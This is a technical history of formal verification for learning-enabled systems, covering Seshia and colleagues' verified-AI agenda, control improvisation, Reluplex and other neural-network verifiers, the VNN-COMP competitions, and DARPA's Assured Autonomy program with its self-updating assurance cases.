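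Lidar or radar can help with "any object", since distance is a physical quantity, but many rules of the road depend on categories. A car should let a pedestrian waiting at the curb cross, obey a police officer's hand signal, and not brake hard for a plastic bag. A formal version of these rules must contain "pedestrian", "waiting" and "police officer", so the Φ for the whole car is hard to specify for the same reason the network was. The rules still work in a simulator, because the engineer who placed the pedestrian in the scene can label it. On a real road, the car has to rely on its learned component to determine whether a rule applies.

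In some uses, such as deciding on loan applications, the network is the whole system. For these cases, Seshia, Desai and colleagues propose partial properties such as monotonicity. If two applicants differ only in income and the network approves the poorer one, it should approve the richer one too, although a network that refuses everybody also satisfies this property.

Machine learning researchers usually state a goal as a quantity to maximize or minimize, whereas Φ is either true or false, so Seshia and colleagues want specification languages that can express both. They also recommend specification mining, which infers requirements from observed behavior and might reveal what people intend. A mined requirement can be no better than the behavior it came from, so if every recorded driver exceeds the speed limit, the mined rule will permit speeding.

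### Modeling systems that learn

In ordinary verification, engineers have a full description of S, a program or circuit, and their main work is to simplify it. They also have a full description of a trained network, but it is enormous. Seshia and colleagues used networks with up to 60 million parameters in their braking example. Some learning systems also keep changing in use, so a proof from the design stage may not cover the system running a month later.

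The proposal's principle here is to develop abstractions and explanations. An abstraction is a simpler model that stands in for the network. If engineers could show that the network reports every object in the lane within 0.2 seconds of its coming into view, the verifier could ignore the 60 million parameters. The car would travel 4 m before the report and 35 m after it, stopping after 39 m, just inside the limit. The hard part would be proving the claim about the network. An abstraction saves work only if establishing it takes less work than proving the original property, and in June 2016 there was little evidence that anybody could do this for large networks.

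An explanation is a reason the learning system outputs along with its prediction, ideally in a logical form that a verifier can use. Machine learning researchers had studied this idea since the 1980s as explanation-based generalization. Explanations would make the system S easier to model, provided that they describe what the network really computes. A plausible but inaccurate explanation would give the verifier the wrong model of S.

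Later versions of the paper add a third idea, the semantic feature space. A picture consists of many thousands of numbers, but most combinations of them look like noise. A traffic scene can be described with far fewer, and Seshia's talk used three to vary a scene: the brightness and the two coordinates of a car's position on the road. With 20 values for each, there are 8,000 scenes, and a program can draw every one and run the network on it. If the network fails, the engineer might learn, for example, that it misses cars at a certain distance in dim light. The result covers only scenes the program can draw, and is limited by how realistically it draws them.

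### Generating data with controlled randomness

The 2016 list gives training data its own heading because learned components depend on their examples. Chip designers already use formal tools to generate random test inputs that satisfy given constraints. Generating traffic scenes is harder because the scenes must look realistic and the whole collection must have a suitable mix. For this, Seshia and colleagues propose randomized formal methods, particularly control improvisation, a problem that Seshia and others introduced in *Control Improvisation* (2014).

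The task is to build an improviser, a program that generates random sequences w under three constraints. A later paper with the same title, *Control Improvisation* (2017), defines them as follows, where I is the set of sequences that satisfy a hard specification, A is the set of those that also satisfy a soft one, and D(w) is the probability that the improviser produces w:

- Hard constraint: every sequence that the improviser produces is in I, so Pr[w ∈ I] = 1.
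- Soft constraint: most of them are also in A, so Pr[w ∈ A] ≥ 1 − ε for a chosen ε.
- Randomness: λ ≤ D(w) ≤ ρ for every w in I, so no sequence comes up too rarely or too often.

Suppose an engineer wants to test the braking car with a simulated pedestrian who either walks (W) or stands (S) in each of four seconds. There are 16 possible sequences. The hard constraint is that the pedestrian walks at least once, which rules out SSSS and leaves 15. The soft constraint is that the pedestrian changes between walking and standing at most once, as most people would. Seven of the 15 satisfy it: WWWW, WWWS, WWSS, WSSS, SWWW, SSWW and SSSW. The engineer sets ε to 0.1, λ to 0.01 and ρ to 0.15.

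One solution picks one of the seven ordinary sequences at random 90% of the time, and one of the other eight the rest of the time. Each ordinary sequence then has a probability of about 0.129 and each odd one, such as WSWS, has 0.0125, all within the limits. The definition also lets the engineer detect contradictory requirements. If the engineer lowered ρ to 0.1, for example, no improviser could meet them all, because the seven ordinary sequences could make up at most 70% of the output and the soft constraint requires 90%.

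*Control Improvisation with Probabilistic Temporal Specifications* (2015) describes a system that controls household lights and appliances in a random but lifelike way. Because several appliances never switched at exactly the same moment in the recorded data, the system learned a hard constraint against doing this. *Reactive Control Improvisation* (2018) adds an opponent, and the three constraints must hold whatever the opponent does. In a small example, the two sides move a counter up and down. The improviser chooses its first move at random, and whenever the opponent pushes the counter to 2 or −2, the improviser moves it back.

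These guarantees cover only the sequences. Before writing the soft constraint, the engineer must find out whether real pedestrians behave like the seven ordinary ones. This is harder for camera pictures, because nobody has an exact definition of a realistic picture. Seshia and colleagues describe the theory as "still in its infancy".

### Scalability and run-time checks

The remaining challenge in the 2016 list was scaling verification. Better SAT and SMT solvers made proofs practical for chips and software, but a self-driving car combines learned components with continuous motion and uncertain human behavior. Formal verification of such systems is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can settle every case. Seshia and colleagues proposed quantitative verification, in which the verifier returns a number, and checks at run time.

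The braking car example shows why a numerical margin is more useful than a yes-or-no answer. On a road with b = 8 the car stops 5 m short of the object, and with b = 7 it stops 1.4 m short. The yes-or-no answer is YES in both cases, so a search program can't use it to decide where to look next. A program that follows the shrinking margin will soon try b = 6, where the car would need 3.3 m more than it has. This turns verification into optimization, for which good tools exist. However, if the search runs in a simulator and stops without finding a violation, that does not prove that none exists.

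Seshia and colleagues accept that some situations will have no proof and propose preparing for them at run time. They cite the Simplex technique, which pairs a complex, error-prone module with a simple backup that engineers have verified. A learned driving program might control the car while the environment assumption holds, and the backup would take over and brake when it fails. The backup still needs the locations of obstacles, so it helps less when the car's perception has failed.

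### The revision of October 2017

In October 2017, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry released a second version with a different fifth challenge, correct-by-construction design. They merged scalability, previously a separate challenge, with data generation into a broader challenge about computational engines for training, testing and verification.

Correct-by-construction design means building a system to satisfy its specification Φ from the start, instead of building it and then verifying it. For learned components, "Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence" proposes formal inductive synthesis, which constructs a program from examples while also requiring it to satisfy a formal specification. A learner proposes a model, and a second program, called an oracle, answers the learner's queries. The oracle might search a simulated braking system for a crash that the network causes, and return the scene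 as a new training example. According to Seshia's talk a month later, a few additional examples of this kind substantially increased a network's accuracy. However, this process does not prove that no crashes remain.

Seshia and colleagues call correct-by-construction design "perhaps the toughest challenge of all", and they doubt that anybody can achieve it for AI-based systems without restrictive assumptions. The change therefore broadened the program without strengthening the guarantees it offered. Engineers would use formal tools to shape a learned component during training, then guard it in use. The group later built two tools on these principles, VerifAI and Scenic, and published a journal version of the paper in 2022.

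### The two lists side by side

In both the 2016 paper and its revision, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry write that their view "complements other perspectives that have been expressed", and cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as the example. They say that they discuss only the role of formal methods and leave aside other ways of making AI systems more reliable. They do not explain how their agenda fits together with the one in *Concrete Problems*. The table matches each of their five challenges from 2016 with the closest of the five problems in that paper.

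| Challenge (2016) | Principle | Closest concrete problem | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment modeling | Derive assumptions from the system and monitor them; learn from data | Robustness to distributional shift | Good |
| Specification | Specify the behavior of the whole system | Negative side effects; reward hacking | Same problem, different remedy |
| Modeling systems that learn | Abstraction and explanation | None | None |
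| Generating training and test data | Randomized formal methods | Robustness to distributional shift | Partial |
| Scalability of verification | Quantitative engines and run-time checks | Safe exploration | Partial, through run-time checks |
| None | None | Scalable oversight | None |

The best match is between environment modeling and distributional shift. The car that monitors its grip on the road and the cleaning robot that is now in a factory both need to detect that the conditions behind their good behavior no longer hold. Amodei and colleagues also blame some bad decisions on insufficient or poorly chosen training data, which connects data generation to the same problem.

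Specification corresponds to side effects and reward hacking, which both come from a wrong Φ. The formula for the braking car can fail in the same way. A car that never moves satisfies it, because the formula requires something only while the car is moving. Formal methods researchers call this vacuous satisfaction and have tools to detect it. These tools do not supply a better formula, and Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry leave most of that work to the engineer, with some help from specification mining. Amodei and colleagues hoped that a robot could learn much of what its designer forgot to specify.

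Seshia and colleagues describe methods from control theory that compute a safe region in advance and let a learning algorithm adjust the controller only inside it. In their discussion of safe exploration, Amodei and colleagues wanted the same protection for a robot that experiments with mops near electrical outlets.

The challenge of modeling systems that learn has no counterpart among the five problems, because a researcher who judges a model by experiment does not need a mathematical description of it. Scalable oversight has no counterpart in the verification program, because a verifier uses the specification Φ instead of a person's feedback and can check against it as often as computing time allows. The closest equivalent in the 2017 revision is the oracle that answers a learner's questions, but it also needs a Φ.

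## The first proofs about neural networks, 2016 and 2017

In June 2016, when Seshia and colleagues listed scale among their five challenges, specialized tools could prove properties of neural networks with at most about 20 hidden units (the units between the input and the output). At Oxford, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, searched systematically for errors in image classifiers with up to 138 million parameters, though their guarantee depended on a condition that was impractical to establish. At Stanford, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved properties of networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions, each with 300 ReLUs, a common type of hidden unit.

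### A proof about two ReLUs

The small network has one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output y:

h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1), h₂ = ReLU(1 − 2x), y = h₁ + h₂

The specification Φ is that y never exceeds 1. Φ holds because y is the distance between 2x and 1, which is largest at x = 0 and x = 1, where it equals 1.

Computing interval bounds is the fastest way to look for a proof. A program takes the range of the input and works out the range of each unit in turn. Here 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for h₂, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove Φ, because the calculation ignores that both units depend on the same x. They cannot both reach 1 at once, since h₁ reaches 1 only at x = 1 and h₂ only at x = 0.

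Case splitting gives an exact answer. Once the verifier assumes that each ReLU is either on (passing its input through) or off (returning zero), the whole network becomes a linear formula:

- If h₁ is on and h₂ is off, x is at least 1/2 and y = 2x − 1, which is at most 1.
- If h₁ is off and h₂ is on, x is at most 1/2 and y = 1 − 2x, which is at most 1.
- If both are on or both are off, x = 1/2 and y = 0.

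A linear programming solver determines whether a set of linear equations and inequalities can all hold at once. In each of the four cases, the solver searches for an x that makes y greater than 1 and finds none, which proves Φ. If Φ were instead the claim that y never exceeds 0.9, the solver would find a counterexample in the first case, such as x = 1.

A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 10⁷³ years, so a practical verifier has to avoid nearly all of them. This is easier when the input region is small. If x lies between 0.7 and 0.8, for example, 2x − 1 is always positive and 1 − 2x is always negative, which leaves only one case.

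### How Reluplex delays the splits

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published a forerunner in 2010. Their networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, which they replaced with straight segments so that an SMT solver could handle it. If the solver returned a counterexample that did not work on the real network, they made the segments shorter and tried again. Huang and colleagues wrote that the 2010 network had six neurons, three of them hidden, and Katz and colleagues wrote that the method never got beyond 20 hidden neurons.

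Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Simplex starts from values that satisfy all the equations but may break the limits on some variables, and it repairs the broken limits one at a time. Reluplex treats ReLUs in the same way, using separate variables for each ReLU's input and output and temporarily allowing the output to differ from the ReLU of the input.

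Suppose the question is whether y can be at least 0.5 in the small network. Let z₁ = 2x − 1 and z₂ = 1 − 2x be the inputs of the two ReLUs. The search could start at x = 0, with z₁ = −1, z₂ = 1 and h₁, h₂ and y all at zero. The linear equations hold, but y is too small and h₂ should be 1. The search then goes as follows:

1. Reluplex raises y to 0.5 by raising h₁ to 0.5.
2. This value of h₁ does not match z₁ = −1, so Reluplex changes z₁ to 0.5. That moves x to 0.75 and z₂ to −0.5.
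3. Now h₁ = ReLU(0.5) and h₂ = ReLU(−0.5) are both correct, and x = 0.75 is a solution.

Reluplex found the answer without splitting any ReLU. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues let Reluplex split a ReLU only after it had tried to repair that ReLU five times.

To prove that y is at most 1, Reluplex searches for a y greater than 1, and it needs to split only h₁. If h₁ is on, x is at least 1/2, so 1 − 2x cannot be positive and h₂ must be zero. That makes y equal to h₁, which is at most 1. If h₁ is off, y equals h₂, which is also at most 1. In the larger networks, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others in this way. When Reluplex reaches a contradiction, it identifies the earlier split that caused it and can undo several splits at once.

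### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and it is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it. Checking these properties is in NP because anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it.

For the second part, they translated a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, "not c" becomes 1 − c, and a clause with the three terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes a single ReLU:

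1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

For each clause, the result is 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds the results of all n clauses, and the formula has a solution exactly when the sum can reach n. Because a network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, the construction needs extra ReLUs that keep each input very close to 0 or 1, and it allows a small error in the sum.

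A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do. But the proof concerns the worst case. Hardware engineers routinely rely on SAT solvers, although SAT is NP-complete too.

### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

The main test of Reluplex was on ACAS Xu, which adapts the ACAS X system analyzed by Platzer's group to unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu recommends turns. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 neural networks that together used less than 3 megabytes.

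Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

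Specifications were easier to write here than for a pedestrian detector, because distances, angles and speeds are physical quantities. Property 3, for example, requires that "clear of conflict" never have the lowest score when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and approaching nearly head-on, and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more. The table gives the results for all ten properties, with the total time for the cases that Reluplex solved.

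| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Other aircraft distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3. Straight ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Straight ahead and moving away, but slower: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 hours |
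| 5. Near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| 9. Near, after weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

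In all, Reluplex found 130 proofs and 36 violations in about ten days of computing, and left five cases unfinished.

The 35 violations of property 2 came from the networks' strong bias toward repeating their previous advice, which Katz and colleagues report was later judged acceptable. So the fault was in Φ, but someone had to examine the counterexamples to find that out. The violation of property 8 was a real error, an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

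Proving the ten properties does not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because each property covers a single piece of advice. A proof about a whole encounter would also need a model of how both aircraft move, which later work on closed-loop analysis added.

Katz and colleagues also checked one network's robustness, meaning whether its advice could change when each input moved by at most δ from a given point. For one of the five points they tried, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and four hours at δ = 0.1. They also defined global robustness, which compares two copies of the network on any two nearby inputs. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and Reluplex could prove global robustness only for small networks.

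### A search in small steps

The Oxford method starts with one picture and a region around it in which a person would see the same thing. Huang and colleagues divide the region into small steps, called manipulations, and check whether the network's answer changes at any of the points they reach. The search can start in a hidden layer and continues in deeper layers with finer steps. They implemented the method in a tool called DLV, which uses the SMT solver Z3.

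A search of separate points can miss an error between them. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a network decides whether a point lies above or below a curve. The first search tried a point and its eight neighbors, each one unit away in one or both directions. The network gave the same answer for all nine, although its answer changed elsewhere in the region. A search with finer steps in the next layer found the change. They prove that the search finds every error if no step jumps over a point with a different answer, but they concede that computing such steps is not practical. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), later versions of the method guarantee this condition for networks with a known limit on how fast the output can change.

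To save time, DLV also splits the region into small groups of values and assumes that the groups affect the output independently. The computation it needs still grows exponentially with the number of groups. On VGG16, an image network with 138 million parameters, DLV changed up to 20,000 of the 3.2 million values in the second layer. It found a change that made the network classify one street sign as a "bird house". It found none for another sign and reported it as safe, but that result covers fewer than 1% of the layer's values.

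Katz and colleagues reasonably objected that finding no errors in such a search is a proof only if the chosen points represent the whole region, whereas Reluplex also covers the points in between. In a revised version of their paper, Huang and colleagues answered that pictures consist of separate brightness levels anyway. They reasonably added that Reluplex might not scale, since even their network for handwritten digits had 630,016 ReLUs.

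Huang and colleagues had some contact with machine learning researchers, and they thank Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to explain adversarial examples, for discussions. They cite the verified AI proposal and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* together as examples of growing attention to AI safety. Katz and colleagues cite the work on adversarial examples but neither agenda.

### Mixed-integer programming

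Mixed-integer programming solves linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. To represent a ReLU with input z and output h, an engineer adds a variable a that is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off, and a constant M at least as large as any value z can take, positive or negative. Four inequalities then describe the ReLU exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ M·a, h ≤ z + M·(1 − a)

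The inequalities force h to equal z when a = 1 and to equal zero when a = 0. The solver first lets a be any fraction between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear. It splits the problem into the cases a = 0 and a = 1 only if the resulting bound is too loose. Adding the last two inequalities gives 2h ≤ z + M for any value of a.

In the small network M can be 1, so h₁ is at most x and h₂ is at most 1 − x. Their sum is at most 1, which proves Φ without any split. With M = 1,000, the same calculation gives only the bound y ≤ 1,000, so good bounds on each ReLU's input are very important.

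Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, and four general SMT solvers on eight simple questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds for each. Gurobi answered three, two of the SMT solvers answered two each, and the other two answered none. But Katz and colleagues had given Gurobi a very large M, the constant that bounds each unit's values in the encoding, which probably made its task harder than necessary. MIPVerify, a later mixed-integer verifier, first computes bounds for each unit so that it can use smaller constants.

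### How rounding breaks a proof

These methods mostly treat a network's calculations as exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. The 32-bit numbers in many networks keep about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. A program that subtracts first and then adds 1 gets 1. Two programs can therefore run the same network on the same input and get slightly different results.

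Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding error to contradict MIPVerify. They darkened a picture until the verifier could only just certify that no small change would alter the network's answer. They then found the permitted change that brought the network closest to a wrong answer, and tried to make the running network give that answer by adding random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixels (on a scale from 0 to 1). They tested 64 pictures on five standard ways of computing the network, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found a wrong answer that MIPVerify had ruled out.

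They had looked for pictures at the edge of what the verifier would certify, so a false certificate for an ordinary picture is much less likely than 82 in 320. But an attacker can look for such pictures too. This kind of failure is more serious than the bugs in Intel's processor and the CompCert compiler, because those lay outside the proofs or in their assumptions, while MIPVerify certified statements that were false for the network as it actually ran.

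Reluplex has the same weakness. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and reset part of the calculation if it exceeded a millionth, but they acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness.

Proving robustness for a slightly larger change than the one claimed may not make up for rounding error, because, as Jia and Rinard point out, nobody knows how large the safety margin has to be. They think exact arithmetic is probably too slow. A verifier can instead round every bound in the safe direction, though the proof then holds only for a particular way of running the network. Developers can also build networks that use only a limited set of values, so that rounding can remove any error.

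### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks, which are sets of related questions (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools from 11 teams, and 3,618 questions in 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

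The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses straight-line bounds like h₁ ≤ x and h₂ ≤ 1 − x in the small network. It passes them from layer to layer on a graphics processor, tightens them, and splits cases only when the bounds are still too loose. The runner-up, Vibecheck, combines several such methods. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

The ACAS Xu networks are still among the benchmarks. There are now 186 questions about them, because the organizers check the first four properties on all 45 networks, and a tool gets 116 seconds for each question. Other benchmarks are far larger:

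| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| ViT | Recognizing images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | Recognizing images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Recognizing images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| VGG16 | Recognizing images | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 |

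How hard a question is depends on more than the number of parameters. The organizers also include image classifiers that their developers trained specifically to be easy to prove robust. In a separate test, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about six of these networks. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, including 14% of the questions about one network.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, but nobody knows the correct answers to most questions in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. A false claim that a property holds may therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds the violation. SobolBox, which came twelfth, reports that a property holds when an extensive search finds no violation, and its developer describes these answers as unsound.

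Two benchmarks test for such mistakes. One contains planted counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. The other turns 3-SAT formulas with known answers into networks, using ReLU constructions inspired by those of Katz and colleagues. The organizers have also tightened their rules on rounding. Previously, a counterexample slightly outside the permitted input region could count as valid, so in principle two contradictory answers could both be correct. Since 2026, the input has had to satisfy the specification exactly.

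Most of the questions still cover only small input regions. In one benchmark, a robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimeter or turns by a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, and the tool has to show that the network still recognizes the object. Another benchmark covers a control system's whole range of states, but its networks have two to six inputs and at most 4,000 parameters.

Ladner and colleagues include one benchmark that involves a language model, safeNLP. The model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 ReLUs classifies the list, for instance to recognize when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. The benchmark's designers generated many rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. A verifier then tries to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof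 does not cover the language model, which might map other rewordings to points outside the box.

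## DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, 2017 to 2022

Reluplex and DLV checked neural networks in isolation. A self-driving vehicle also has sensors, brakes and a controller, and it has to react when conditions change. On August 16, 2017, DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a research program on the safety of whole systems like these. Sandeep Neema conceived and managed the program after joining DARPA's Information Innovation Office in July 2016, according to his DARPA speaker biography, *Dr. Sandeep Neema*.

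Neema's *Assured Autonomy* (2017), a briefing for bidders, contrasted two braking systems. In the first, a driver presses the pedal and software passes the command to the brakes. Engineers know how to assure the safety of this system, but not of the second, in which a camera, a neural network and a controller that learns how the car responds decide when to brake. The program's goal was to "guarantee safety properties in adversarial environments", though a footnote defined assurance more modestly as "a positive declaration intended to give confidence".

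### Why the Defense Department wanted it

The Department of Defense expected to rely more on unmanned vehicles in the air, on land and at sea. According to DARPA's web page *Assured Autonomy*, a vehicle that needs a lot of operator attention brings only limited gains. Vehicles increasingly depended on machine learning to operate more independently in unpredictable places, but machine learning came without mathematical guarantees of correctness. In 2016 the Defense Science Board, which advises the department, had stressed that operators must be able to tell whether a deployed system is still reliable.

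Existing safety standards offered little help. In the program's announcement, DARPA (2017) quoted Neema as saying that the standards were mainly for systems with a person in the loop and assumed that a system does not learn once it is in use.

Another option was to test an autonomous vehicle until its accident rate was shown to be as low as human drivers'. Neema cited a 2016 estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that this would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. The 500 years assumes a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The numbers are large because accidents are rare. If a vehicle completes N independent trials without an accident, engineers can claim with 95% confidence only that its accident rate is below about 3/N per trial. To show a rate below one in a million, they would need about 3 million trials without an accident, and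 they might have to start again after changing the software. Simulation could replace some trials, but DARPA thought it gave very little confidence about rare, severe accidents.

Neema limited the program to movement. The defense news site C4ISRNET reported that the vehicles would decide how to maneuver on a mission that people had defined, but would not make combat decisions. Neema wanted "a quantifiable level of assurance", especially for navigation and collision avoidance, and warned that "providing comprehensive proofs is really hard".

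### The four technical areas

Neema started from the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. For a conventional vehicle, engineers complete this argument before the vehicle enters service, using proofs, simulations and tests. Such evidence is weaker for a learned component, which may behave differently when its surroundings differ from its training data. Neema's diagrams therefore label much of the evidence "conditional". Engineers produce it during design, and the vehicle checks during operation whether its conditions still hold. DARPA called this combination continual assurance. This resembles the introspection that Seshia and colleagues proposed, in which a car monitors the assumptions behind its proof.

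The work on *design for assurance* was to produce tools for modeling, verifying and simulating systems with learned parts. DARPA asked for architectures that preserve proven properties when engineers combine components, and for simulations that provoke unexpected behavior. It also asked for proofs of liveness, meaning that something desirable eventually happens, such as the car reaching its destination. The car that never moves satisfies the braking formula but would fail this requirement.

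Under *Assurance monitoring and control*, teams were to develop algorithms that stay within safety limits while they learn, monitors that enforce hard limits, and monitors that detect when the operating environment diverges from the training environment.

For *dynamic assurance*, researchers had to give assurance cases a formal meaning so that a program could determine whether an argument still held and how much confidence it deserved. They also had to find ways to generate the arguments from design descriptions, since a large case would take too much work to write by hand.

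The fourth area, *integration and experimentation platforms*, supplied vehicles, simulators and unclassified test problems. Neema expected two platforms, to show that the tools worked on more than one type of vehicle. A team that won a platform contract could not work on the other three areas, so no team would design the tests for its own tools.

### Phases and targets

Neema planned three phases, the first of 18 months and the others of 15 months each, from 2018 to 2022. His briefing includes these targets, which he marked as illustrations:

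| Measure | Starting point | Phase 1 (18 months) | Phase 2 (15 months) | Phase 3 (15 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State dimensions that tools can handle | 10 or more, with no learned components | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learning-enabled components | None | 1–2, low complexity | 2–4, medium | 4–6, high |
| Monitoring overhead | None given | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence | None given | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
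| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1 times as many | 0.01 times | 0.001 times |

State dimensions are the quantities that describe a system at one moment. The braking car has two, its speed and its distance from the object. The number of possible combinations of values grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so faster computers alone could not take a tool from the Phase 1 target to the Phase 3 target. Overhead is the share of the system's normal resources that the monitors use.

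The last target would leave only 10 to 100 physical trials. By the statistical rule above, 100 trials without an accident show that the accident rate is below about 3%, and ten show only that it is below about 26%. Any further confidence in safety would have to come from proofs, simulations and monitors, so this target depended on meeting all the others.

Neema illustrated the phases with an imaginary autonomous ship that follows another vessel without breaking the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. In Phase 1, a network recognizes other vessels and works out how the rules apply to them. In Phase 2, the ship learns the other vessel's evasive tactics and plans its own course, using reinforcement learning or imitation. In Phase 3, it learns how both vessels move, and a physical stand-in for the ship replaces the simulations.

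### An assurance case that updates itself

Suppose the braking car with a camera travels at 20 m/s on a dry road, where it needs 35 m to stop after its network reports a pedestrian. A small assurance case could contain three claims:

- Main claim: the car will not hit a pedestrian in its lane.
- Braking claim: the car stops within 35 m of a report. The evidence is a proof, on the condition that the brakes slow the car by at least 8 m/s².
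- Detection claim: the network reports every pedestrian before the distance falls below 35 m. The evidence is a large set of road tests, on the condition that the camera's view is as clear as it was in those tests.

One monitor estimates the road's grip, and another measures the contrast of the camera's images. When the car enters fog, the contrast drops below any level in the tests. The monitor reports fog, so the test results no longer support the detection claim or the main claim that depends on it. The car may still be safe, because the network may still detect everyone, but there is no longer any evidence that it is.

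The program that evaluates the case then looks for a speed at which the evidence still supports the main claim. If the engineers also tested the network in fog of this density and found that it reports pedestrians at 15 m, the car can slow to 12 m/s. At that speed it travels 6 m while reacting and 9 m while braking, a total of 15 m, so the claim is supported again. If they never tested in fog, the car has to stop or hand over to a driver. Slowing from 20 to 12 m/s takes at least a second, during which the claim is unsupported. To avoid this gap, the monitor must react while the fog is still thin enough for the network to detect pedestrians 35 m ahead.

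An assurance case of this kind needs evidence for the further claim that the fog monitor works. It also does not cover cases where the network misses a pedestrian in clear weather, because every monitored condition still holds.

The software company Galois planned a similar sequence in *Assured Learning*. When an assumption from the design stage fails, the system reassesses its level of assurance and either informs the user or changes its behavior. Gabor Karsai's team at Vanderbilt University wanted to make the assurance argument "a dynamic, operational concept", as Karsai put it in *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI*.

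The Vanderbilt team also estimated risk numerically with its tool ReSonAte, which Sigdel describes in *Tools for Assured Autonomy*. ReSonAte uses bow-tie diagrams, which show how a threat can lead to an accident and which safeguards could prevent it. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car once every 1,000 km, and the car's detection and braking fail in one of 10,000 such cases in clear weather. The car then hits somebody about once in 10 million km. If they fail in one of 50 cases in fog, it hits somebody about once in 50,000 km, or 200 times as often. ReSonAte recalculates such probabilities as the state of the system and its environment changes. The results depend on estimated failure rates, and engineers usually have the least data about unusual conditions, where they need it most.

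### Teams, platforms and money

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) names three groups with successful demonstrations at the end of Phase 1:

| Platform | Evaluation team | Technology teams | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test aircraft and a flight simulator | Boeing | University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace; SGT Inc. | Taxiing along a centerline and avoiding obstacles |
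| Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle | US Army Ground Vehicle Systems Center | HRL Laboratories | Following a path around obstacles |
| Unmanned undersea vehicle | Northrop Grumman | Vanderbilt University; University of Pennsylvania | Inspecting seafloor infrastructure without a map |

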